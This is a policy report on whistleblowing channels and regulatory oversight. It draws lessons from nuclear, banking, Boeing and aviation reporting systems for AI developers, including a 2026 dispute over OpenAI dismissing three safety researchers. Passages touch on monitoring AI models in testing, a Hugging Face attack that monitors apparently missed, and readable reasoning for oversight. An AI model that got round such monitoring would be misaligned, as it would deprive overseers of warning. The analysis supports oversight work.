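Most of this would suit an AI developer. Millstone had around 2,600 workers, including contractors, which is roughly the size of some AI companies. The NRC's leverage wouldn't carry over, though. The company lost money every day its reactors stood idle and needed the NRC's permission to restart them, but nobody needs a regulator's permission to restart an AI laboratory. A monitor with free access would also see model weights and training methods, so its staff would need security checks and strict limits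 on their next jobs. Nuclear plants have detailed written procedures, which make it easier to tell whether a concern was right. In AI research, a monitor would more often have to judge whether the company gave a reasonable answer to an open question.

Regulators can first take a milder step and send the company a warning letter. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) describes how workers at nuclear plants sometimes tell Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors that they are reluctant to report problems to management. The NRC then warns the owner that the plant may have a "chilled work environment". California's Attorney General could probably send an AI developer a similar letter without a new law, provided that enough people had complained to keep the letter from identifying any one of them.

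### The whistleblowers' champion and Barclays

British financial regulators tried to make one senior person responsible for each firm's channel. Since March 2016, insurers and all but the smallest banks have had to appoint a *whistleblowers' champion*, who oversees the channel's integrity, independence and effectiveness. *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook, says the champion should normally be a non-executive director, a board member who doesn't help to run the firm. The champion doesn't have to handle cases. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the board gets a report on the channel at least once a year, which the regulator can ask to see. A firm that loses an employment tribunal case against a whistleblower has to tell the FCA promptly.

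The first big test came soon after, in June 2016, when Barclays received an anonymous letter, supposedly from a shareholder, with allegations that partly concerned its chief executive, Jes Staley. Staley tried to find out who wrote it. The bank had to have a champion by then, but the detailed rules on channels did not start until September.

In May 2018 the two regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430. The Bank of England says they found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he had lacked integrity. The regulators also ordered Barclays to report to them every year on its handling of whistleblowing, including every case against a senior manager and every attempt to identify an anonymous reporter. The champions had to vouch personally for the system each year. These requirements covered cases until the end of 2020.

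That December, New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million over the same affair and required a written plan for improvement. According to the law firm Orrick (2018), Barclays had already introduced procedures to recognise concerns that arrived outside the official channel, avoid passing a report up to the person it accused, and preserve anonymity. WealthBriefing reports that the department thought the bank's programme was suitable on the whole, but that a few powerful executives had not accepted the importance of anonymity. An inspector who read only the bank's policy would not have learned about the executives' attitude.

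In 2018, the FCA checked how a range of banks were applying its champion rule. Its *Retail and Wholesale Banking* review found that all had appointed someone suitably senior and independent, but that some annual reports to boards contained too little analysis, especially at firms with few cases. Most firms needed to document their investigations better, and some wrongly told staff that they had to report internally before going to the FCA.

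*Silence in the City 2* (2020), by the British whistleblowing charity Protect, looked at 352 finance workers who had called the charity's advice line between 2017 and 2019. It found that 93% had raised their concern with their employer, up from 78% in Protect's 2012 study. However, 70% said they had been victimised or dismissed, or had resigned. HR Magazine's *Rise in whistleblower victimisation calls for review to legislation* reports that the share whom employers victimised or disciplined rose from 22% just before the rules took effect to 31% just after, while resignations fell from 16% to 12%. People call an advice line when things are going badly, so these figures can't show how banks treat a typical employee who reports a concern. But they suggest that the rules got more people to use the channels without making it much safer.

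Managers may not have become more accepting of anonymity either. In a survey by the law firm Freshfields, 61% of British finance managers thought it important to know a whistleblower's identity, up from 26% in its 2020 survey. Some may simply want to ask follow-up questions, but Staley too wanted to know who a whistleblower was.

AI regulators could learn a good deal from Britain. A law could require a named director to vouch for the reporting channel, and a list of every attempt to identify an anonymous reporter would take little work to produce. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also found a bank that checked the employment records of people who had reported concerns for 12 to 18 months after an investigation, to see whether anyone had punished them. An AI developer could likewise track their pay, promotions and new share grants and compare these with those of similar colleagues, though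 only for people who gave their names.

The threat behind the British rule would be harder to copy, because executives of AI developers do not need a regulator's approval. The FCA and PRA approve the people who hold senior jobs in banks, and the FCA warns that harming a whistleblower can call a manager's fitness for the job into question.

### Boeing after January 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, began to closely examine how Boeing built its planes and whether its workers could raise problems.

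Boeing already had an internal reporting system called Speak Up. An expert panel that Congress had required after two earlier 737 MAX crashes was also reviewing the company's safety culture. Its report, published in late February after more than 250 interviews, found that what senior managers believed about safety differed from what other staff experienced. The panel also doubted that Boeing's reporting systems ensured open communication without retaliation. It had started work in 2023, before the accident, so its criticism was not just a reaction to it.

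Two days after the report came out, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems, and told it to take the panel's findings into account. Boeing delivered the plan at the end of May. It also said that Speak Up reports had risen by about 500% from the year before. This could mean that workers had begun to trust the system, but a widely reported accident and repeated appeals from managers would increase reports even if trust hadn't changed. To tell the difference, the FAA would need to know how many of the new reports were true, what Boeing did about them, and what happened to the people who made them.

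Boeing and the FAA chose six measures to track the plan, all of them about production, such as hours of rework and shortages of parts. None measured whether staff felt safe to report. The six are sensible measures of quality, but falling rework could mean either that managers were listening or that workers had stopped writing up defects.

Mike Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, admitted to senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too "hands off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The agency put more inspectors in the factories, where they could talk to mechanics directly. An AI regulator could also put staff on site, but they would learn little about a model without access to its logs. Like the NRC, the FAA could also make delay expensive, and it limited 737 MAX production to 38 planes a month until October 2025. AI regulators mostly can't slow a developer's work while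 they wait for its channel to improve.

### Reading the numbers

Companies and regulators usually describe a channel with five measures, all of which can mislead.

| Measure | How to work it out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Reports in a year ÷ employees × 100 | The company decides what counts as a report |
| Share anonymous | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | A high share may mean fear, or just that the anonymous line is easy to use |
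| Share confirmed | Reports found at least partly true ÷ reports closed | The company's own investigators decide what is true |
| Days to close | The median number of days from receiving a report to closing it | Closing a case early looks the same as solving it quickly |
| Retaliation complaints | Complaints in a year that someone suffered for reporting | People who are afraid may not complain |

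Suppose a developer with 2,000 employees received 40 reports last year and 15 this year, a fall from 2 to 0.75 per 100 employees. The company says it has become safer.

A regulator should first rule out some ordinary explanations. The company may have employed fewer people on risky work, or changed its definitions, as Millstone did with its focus areas. If it now sends disagreements about safety to a separate review and doesn't count them, that alone could explain the fall. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If reports arrived independently, a total of around 40 would usually vary by about six from year to year. The true variation is probably larger, because one bad launch can produce ten reports, but 15 is still far below 40. At a small developer, a fall from four reports to one could easily be due to chance.

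The next table gives invented figures for two versions of the company, one in which problems have become rarer and one in which staff have become more afraid.

| | Last year | This year, fewer problems | This year, more fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Anonymous reports | 12 (30%) | 5 (33%) | 11 (73%) |
| Confirmed reports | 20 (50%) | 8 (53%) | 12 (80%) |
| Retaliation complaints | 1 | 0 | 0 |
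| Safety failures found by monitoring or audits | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Of these, failures that staff had reported first | 20 (40%) | 8 (40%) | 5 (10%) |
| Staff who say in a survey that they had a concern | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Of these, staff who told someone | 80 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 45 (45%) |
| Reports about the company to the regulator | 3 | 1 | 9 |

The number of retaliation complaints doesn't show whether a channel works, because it falls to zero both when employees trust the channel and when they are too afraid to use it. The share of reports that are confirmed can mislead a regulator that treats a rise as good news. Frightened employees may report only when they have proof, so the share rises while early warnings disappear.

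The best evidence is the number of failures that monitoring or audits found, because it doesn't depend on employees' willingness to report. If failures fell about as much as reports did, the company's explanation is probably right. If failures stayed at 50 and staff had reported only five of them beforehand, people are seeing problems and keeping quiet. AI developers are well placed to make this comparison because their systems log so much automatically. They could lower the count by looking for fewer failures, so the regulator should check that the monitoring hasn't changed.

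Reports to the regulator can also help show whether a company's channel works. Travers agreed in 1997, in reply to a critic of Millstone, that allegations sent to the NRC were one measure of whether the plant's staff felt free to raise concerns. But nine reports could all come from one angry team, or result from a publicity campaign by the regulator. In Britain, the FCA received 1,041 reports in 2021–22, and its *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* lists breaches of the rules on internal channels among their typical subjects. A report about the channel itself is probably more useful to an inspector than the total number of reports.

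### What the EU's Code of Practice says

The EU included some of these measures in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, though they may also comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

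In that chapter, companies promise to promote a healthy "risk culture", which roughly means that staff think about risks and feel able to discuss them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives examples of what this looks like. Four of them concern reporting:

- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know how to do so, and understand the company's safety framework.
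- Staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance by publishing it.
- The company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe. Retaliation here includes legal action and bad evaluations.

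The first two examples are unusual because they are about results, so a company can't meet them just by setting up a hotline. But the code joins its examples with "and/or", so a signatory could publish its policy, skip the survey and argue that its culture is healthy. The code also sets no threshold for how many staff must say they are comfortable raising concerns. The example on retaliation covers people who go to the authorities but not those who tell only a manager, although the EU directive also protects people who report breaches of law internally.

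The survey is the example most worth making compulsory. The AI Office could suggest a few standard questions so that the answers are comparable, and ask signatories for the results every year. Because there are only a handful of large developers, it could soon see which company's staff were most reluctant to speak.

### Who has the power to inspect a channel

The EU has the clearest legal basis, because the AI Office can demand information from developers. Signatories to the code also keep track of their processes and key decisions on systemic risk, so that they can show on request that they followed it. The office could therefore ask for survey results, anonymised case lists and an explanation of how the company acted on reports. Its AI Act powers over general-purpose models mainly cover documents and access to the models, and don't include an express right to interview staff in private.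 National authorities, not the AI Office, enforce the directive's rules on internal channels, so a full inspection might need both the office and a national authority.

In California, SB 53 requires a reporting channel but doesn't provide for inspections of it. The Attorney General can investigate and could subpoena the quarterly reports that directors receive. Those reports may be the best evidence available, since the law doesn't require companies to keep records of individual cases. But a subpoena is better suited to a suspected violation than to a routine check. A short amendment could fix this by requiring companies to keep case records for a few years and show them to the state each year, with names removed.

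New York doesn't appear to require AI developers to have an internal channel, so officials there would have nothing to inspect unless they were investigating some other violation. But the Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office, has more experience of judging channels than most AI regulators. Soon after the Barclays case, it recommended ten elements of a good programme, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2019) lists. They include trained investigators, procedures for conflicts of interest, follow-up on valid complaints and support from senior leaders. The department could fine Barclays because banking law let it treat weak controls as an unsafe way to run a bank. It has no such power over an AI developer's channel, but it could publish a version of its list for AI companies and ask them to explain, voluntarily at first, how well they meet it.

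## Effects on a company's work, secrecy and trust

A reporting programme can change how a company works even if nobody contacts a regulator. Managers who know a report is possible may fix problems sooner, or they may stop writing them down. Few studies have measured either effect at AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

### Earlier repairs, better-informed boards and fewer leaks

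Internal reports help a company mainly by saving it time. A badly secured test environment may take an hour to repair if an engineer reports it before a test starts, but the company may face a lawsuit and months of questions from Congress if the victim of an attack finds the flaw first.

OpenAI may have missed such a chance. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to the company from 20 House Democrats, dated 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers write that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On the date of the letter, OpenAI said that in a replay, its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead.

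Replaying an attack is an easy test for a monitor, because the monitor's designers already know what the attack looked like. Still, better monitoring might have given OpenAI a day's notice. Two people had apparently asked for it, but their warning didn't help the company because nobody acted on it.

Boards can also learn things that executives would rather not tell them. In 2018, accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch wrote on the website of NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, that many executive teams had a "goal" of zero reports. A company can easily reach this goal by not telling staff about the reporting channel. Directors who see the reports every quarter, as SB 53 requires, can at least ask why there are none. It is less clear that they then make better decisions. At Boeing, senior managers misjudged what staff experienced even though the company had a reporting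 system.

A good internal channel probably also reduces leaks to the press, since someone who gets a serious answer from the company has less reason to call a journalist. But the evidence for this is thin. Stubben and Welch found no link between heavier use of internal channels and the number of reports to regulators, and they did not study leaks.

### Two million internal reports

The best evidence that internal reports help companies is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which AIWI cites in its campaign. The study used records of nearly two million reports, on matters such as accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft, from a firm that runs reporting channels for listed American companies. The researchers did not see names or the text of the reports. They judged how actively each company used its channel by how many reports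 it received, how much information these contained and how often managers reviewed them, and then looked at the company's lawsuits, settlements and fines.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study with just over 900 companies, gives the size of the effects. The table shows the outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the channel, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its channel more than five-sixths of the others do.

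| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total paid in settlements |
|---|---|---|
| The following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% less |
| The following three years (material lawsuits) | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% less |

A company that would otherwise have paid $50 million in settlements over three years would save about $10 million, if the channel caused the difference.

There is some reason to think that reporting reduced lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, even though more wrongdoing should lead to more of both. This fits the idea that managers use reports to deal with problems before they reach court. The lawsuits also came after the reports, so they can't have directly affected how many reports were made.

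But the study compares companies that chose how to run their channels, and good management could explain both results. Companies that used their channels most were older and more profitable, while those with weak corporate governance or signs of manipulated earnings used them less. To separate the effect of reports from that of good management, researchers would need something that changed the number of reports without changing the managers, such as a law that required some companies, but not similar ones, to open a channel.

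The results may also not carry over to AI. All the companies were customers of one provider, and much of what their staff reported was ordinary misconduct. Lawsuits reflect such misconduct reasonably well, but they are a poor measure of a company's ability to avoid a rare disaster, because a reckless developer could go years without causing one or being sued.

*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment that tested reporting channels where punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, which its authors consider usual in practice. They warn that a channel can use a lot of resources and make a company look compliant while misconduct is common. Participants in a laboratory don't risk their careers, but an AI developer that opened a hotline and then ignored the reports could also give its directors the false impression that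 the company was compliant.

### Investigations, guarded talk and missing records

The time spent investigating reports is probably the easiest effect to estimate. If a developer with 2,000 employees receives 40 reports a year and each takes five days to investigate, the total is 200 working days, or about one full-time employee's work for a year. The developer can spare that much time, although the few experts who can read a model's test logs may have more urgent work.

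Pausing a model costs more than an ordinary investigation, so a false alarm that leads to a pause matters much more. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each. A one-day pause would cost $720,000 if the chips stood idle, and less if the company gave them other work. Ten such idle days a year would cost $7.2 million, or about 1.4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue.

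Employees might also talk less freely. Safety researchers often speculate aloud about how a model could go wrong, and many of their ideas turn out to be wrong. A researcher who fears that a colleague will send a half-formed remark to the Attorney General may keep it to herself, and the team could lose an early warning. How often this happens is hard to say. Most employees probably have more to fear from a manager, who decides their pay, than from a colleague's report, which the law protects only if it describes a danger or a breach.

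There is better evidence that legal threats lead companies to keep fewer written records. In American antitrust cases, judges criticised Google for letting employees' chats be deleted automatically and for teaching staff to avoid writing things that might look bad in court. Google was worried about competition lawsuits, but an AI developer worried about whistleblowers would have the same motive to avoid creating written evidence. With fewer records, its engineers would find it harder to work out why a test had gone wrong. A legislature could discourage this by requiring developers to keep test logs and records of safety decisions for a few years.

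### How aviation gets people to report their own mistakes

Engineers may also keep quiet about a mistake because they made it themselves. Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem since the 1970s by offering limited immunity in exchange for information.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

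The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection of reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes an incident to NASA, including any mistake of their own.
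2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details and send back a slip that proves the date of the report.
3. NASA adds the anonymous version to a public database, and alerts the FAA and others if the report reveals a hazard.
4. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, the reporter can show the slip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence.

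The immunity applies only if the reporter filed within ten days, has not committed another violation in the past five years, and made the mistake inadvertently. It doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

The system has collected more than a million reports, including many about near misses that left no other record. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some pilots file mainly to protect themselves. But a pilot who files for that reason may still describe a badly marked runway accurately.

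NASA's system protects people from the FAA, but not from their employers. Airlines' *Aviation Safety Action Programs* try to protect them from both. Under a written agreement, employees send reports to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. The members have to agree on whether to accept a report and what to do about it. If they accept it, the FAA takes no legal action against the employee, and the airline normally agrees not to punish them for what they reported. The committee can still require extra training. It rejects reports that involve crimes, drugs, alcohol, falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

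Because the airline and the FAA both take part, the airline can fix a problem at once and the FAA hears about events it would probably never have discovered. But the arrangement depends on employees trusting the airline. American Airlines, which pioneered the idea in 1994, let its pilots' programme lapse in October 2008 because it and the union couldn't agree on how far a report should protect a pilot from discipline. Pilots' programmes at Delta, Comair and US Airways also lapsed around that time amid similar disputes. American and its pilots later agreed on new terms.

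The Transportation Department's inspector general also criticised the programmes in 2009. He found that the FAA's unclear guidance had let some people treat them as an amnesty, and that the FAA made too little use of the data.

The airlines' version of NASA's system is a better model for an AI regulator than NASA's own. AI engineers have no licence for the state to suspend, so the state has little to waive. They fear losing their jobs and shares. Suppose an engineer leaves an outside connection open in a test environment and reports it within ten days. The developer could agree not to discipline her, and the regulator could agree not to fine the developer for an inadvertent breach that it repairs. Most AI developers have no union, so staff would have to elect someone to the committee.

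Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because there are so few large AI developers that even a vague description of an escaped model might identify the company. The exchange would also cover only honest mistakes. Regulators would still need ordinary whistleblower protection for deliberate acts, such as a manager telling an engineer to drop her concern.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

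American Airlines and its pilots had a written agreement to argue over, but in October 2026 OpenAI and three of its former researchers disagreed about which rule the researchers had broken.

The company had recently promised more openness. Koch and colleagues recount that on 12 September Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four commitments, including one to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means that no court can enforce it.

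OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang two days after the signing, according to Koch and colleagues. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the attack independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

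The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust that its work required. It also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reports.

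Each of the three describes a different reason. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collects their statements:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says that the company accused her of opening an executive's email. It had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never finished the job. Koch and colleagues add that, by her account, she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.
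- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. According to Koch and colleagues, he says OpenAI told him that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

The researchers also deny leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which published an article on the subject on 1 September.

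More details came out later in October. OpenAI suspected that an outside expert had received information about the design of its models through the messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin names the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

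In their letter of 29 October, led by Representative Greg Casar, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, a promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and a continued pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there was independent oversight.

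#### What is established and what is disputed

The two sides disagree on most of the important points, but both agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and objected to how they had handled information. Nobody seems to dispute that contact with METR was part of Korbak's job.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | Yes, after a thorough investigation, though it has not published the details | No, they stayed within the mandates of their jobs |
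| Did contact with evaluators lead to the dismissals? | It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack | Korbak and Balesni say the company gave this as the reason |
| What was the motive? | A loss of trust | Balesni says they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |
| Are staff now afraid to speak? | The dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out | Yes, partly because of how the company has talked about the dismissals |

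The self-deleting chats prove little, because people use them for privacy as well as for leaking secrets, and the deletion also removed messages that might have cleared the researchers. The timing is also weak evidence, because a company can promise to hire an auditor and still dismiss someone for giving the auditor more than the agreed material. The most useful evidence would be any written instructions on what Korbak and Balesni were allowed to share, together with OpenAI's investigation file.

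The three say in their letter that the company's communications have made current employees "afraid to speak", which could be true whoever is right about the rest of the dispute. They can't know how widespread this fear is, and they have an interest in claiming it exists. But there is a convincing reason for it. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious ones will avoid outside evaluators altogether. Wang warned those who remain that "you could be next, without being told why". OpenAI could test the claim with an anonymous survey run by an outside body, and could reduce the fear by publishing an anonymised account of which rules the three had broken.

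#### Does the law protect sharing with an evaluator?

California law probably doesn't protect employees who report concerns to private evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research. The Institute for Law & AI doesn't list such evaluators among the recipients for SB 53 and section 1102.5. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets wouldn't help either, because an evaluator is neither an official nor a lawyer.

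Employment in California is also normally "at will", so OpenAI can dismiss someone without proving misconduct, as long as its reason isn't illegal. The researchers would have a better case if they had also told their managers about a suspected breach of the law and could connect their dismissals to that report. OpenAI would then cite the mishandled information as an independent reason for dismissing them.

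The federal bill S. 1792 might protect contact with METR, because OpenAI had asked METR to investigate and METR could therefore count as a hired auditor. The bill seems less likely to protect an informal chat with a researcher elsewhere.

If a legislature protected reports to hired evaluators, it could also require the evaluators to promise confidentiality and require the developer to write down in advance what its contact person may share. Written limits would also help an honest company, because it could show exactly which limit an employee had crossed.

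### Will companies tell their staff less, or more?

Any employee who knows about a problem could report it, so a company might respond to a reporting law by telling fewer people. Suppose that each person who knows of a serious flaw has a 2% chance of telling a regulator, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 64% if 50 people know (1 − 0.98^50) and about 10% if five do.

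A company that restricts access to its work to avoid reports makes its models less safe, because fewer people can spot flaws. Suppose each person with access to a test has an independent 5% chance of noticing a hidden flaw. The chance that at least one person notices is about 92% with 50 people, but only about 23% with five. This loss of safety should deter managers who have to sell the model afterwards, though it might not deter those who would rather not know about its flaws.

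The Institute for Law & AI predicts the opposite. Under SB 53, an employee can tell the Attorney General that the company has failed to report a critical safety incident on time. An employee who doesn't know that the company has already reported the incident might go to the Attorney General unnecessarily. The company can prevent this by telling its staff about the report, which takes almost no effort.

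Both predictions could come true in the same company. Managers would have good reason to announce that they had reported an incident, and equally good reason to say little about an unreleased model or a decision not to report. The Institute's argument applies only to matters the company has disclosed, where a regulator has the least need for information from employees.

Outsiders would find it difficult to tell why a developer had become more secretive, because developers also have reason to protect information from spies and competitors. Free Press Journal notes that the three dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. If OpenAI now limits who can see its model designs, it may be trying to prevent theft rather than whistleblowing. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify giving METR and other auditors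 less access.

Regulators can encourage companies to tell staff more. They could require a developer to show each incident report to the employees who worked on the matter, with security details removed where necessary. Those employees would then know that the state had been told, and they would be the people most likely to notice errors in the report. Regulators could also ask questions when a company cuts staff access to safety tests without explanation.

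### Trust between companies and regulators

Employee reports might make companies less open with regulators too. Much of what a regulator learns comes from informal conversations, in which a developer may mention problems it isn't required to disclose. If officials have already heard an employee's version, the developer's lawyers may want to control every answer and provide only what the law requires, which would make communication slower and more formal.

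Employee reporting could also increase regulators' trust in a company, because they have more reason to believe an account they can check. If a developer says that nobody warned it about a danger, and its staff feel free to contact the regulator but haven't done so, their silence is evidence for the company's claim. Fear of retaliation therefore hurts an honest company, because officials can't use its staff's silence to tell it apart from a dishonest one.

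OpenAI's dealings with Congress since the Hugging Face attack fit the second account better, though members of Congress are not regulators and have political motives. In August, Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked the company for information. A follow-up letter from his office (2026) says OpenAI replied by citing independent assessments by METR and Redwood Research. On 2 September, Casar called the reply "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had not released its logs, according to a press release from his office (2026). A week later, a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI had limited an independent audit of the attack.

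By the end of October, the lawmakers had also learned of the two employees' early warnings, which OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned. The company had relied on outside evaluators to reassure Congress, then dismissed the employee who was METR's technical contact. Even if the dismissal was justified, lawmakers now have more reason to wonder what the evaluators weren't told.

The lawmakers distrusted OpenAI's account before the dismissals, so employee reports can't have been the original cause of their distrust. Earlier disclosure of the warnings might have embarrassed OpenAI, but it would have come from the company itself. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, lists greater trust and transparency among the benefits of internal reporting systems. This claim is more believable where managers respond to the reports and tell regulators what they have learned.

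A company could easily damage that trust by trying to find out who used SB 53's anonymous channel. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law doesn't expressly forbid this and that companies can often succeed, especially if few employees have access to the channel. Searching personal phones would make identification easier, and might also reveal messages to a lawyer or a regulator. California could forbid attempts to identify anonymous reporters and require an outside lawyer to filter any search of an employee's phone. A company could then still investigate a real leak without its managers learning who had spoken to the state.
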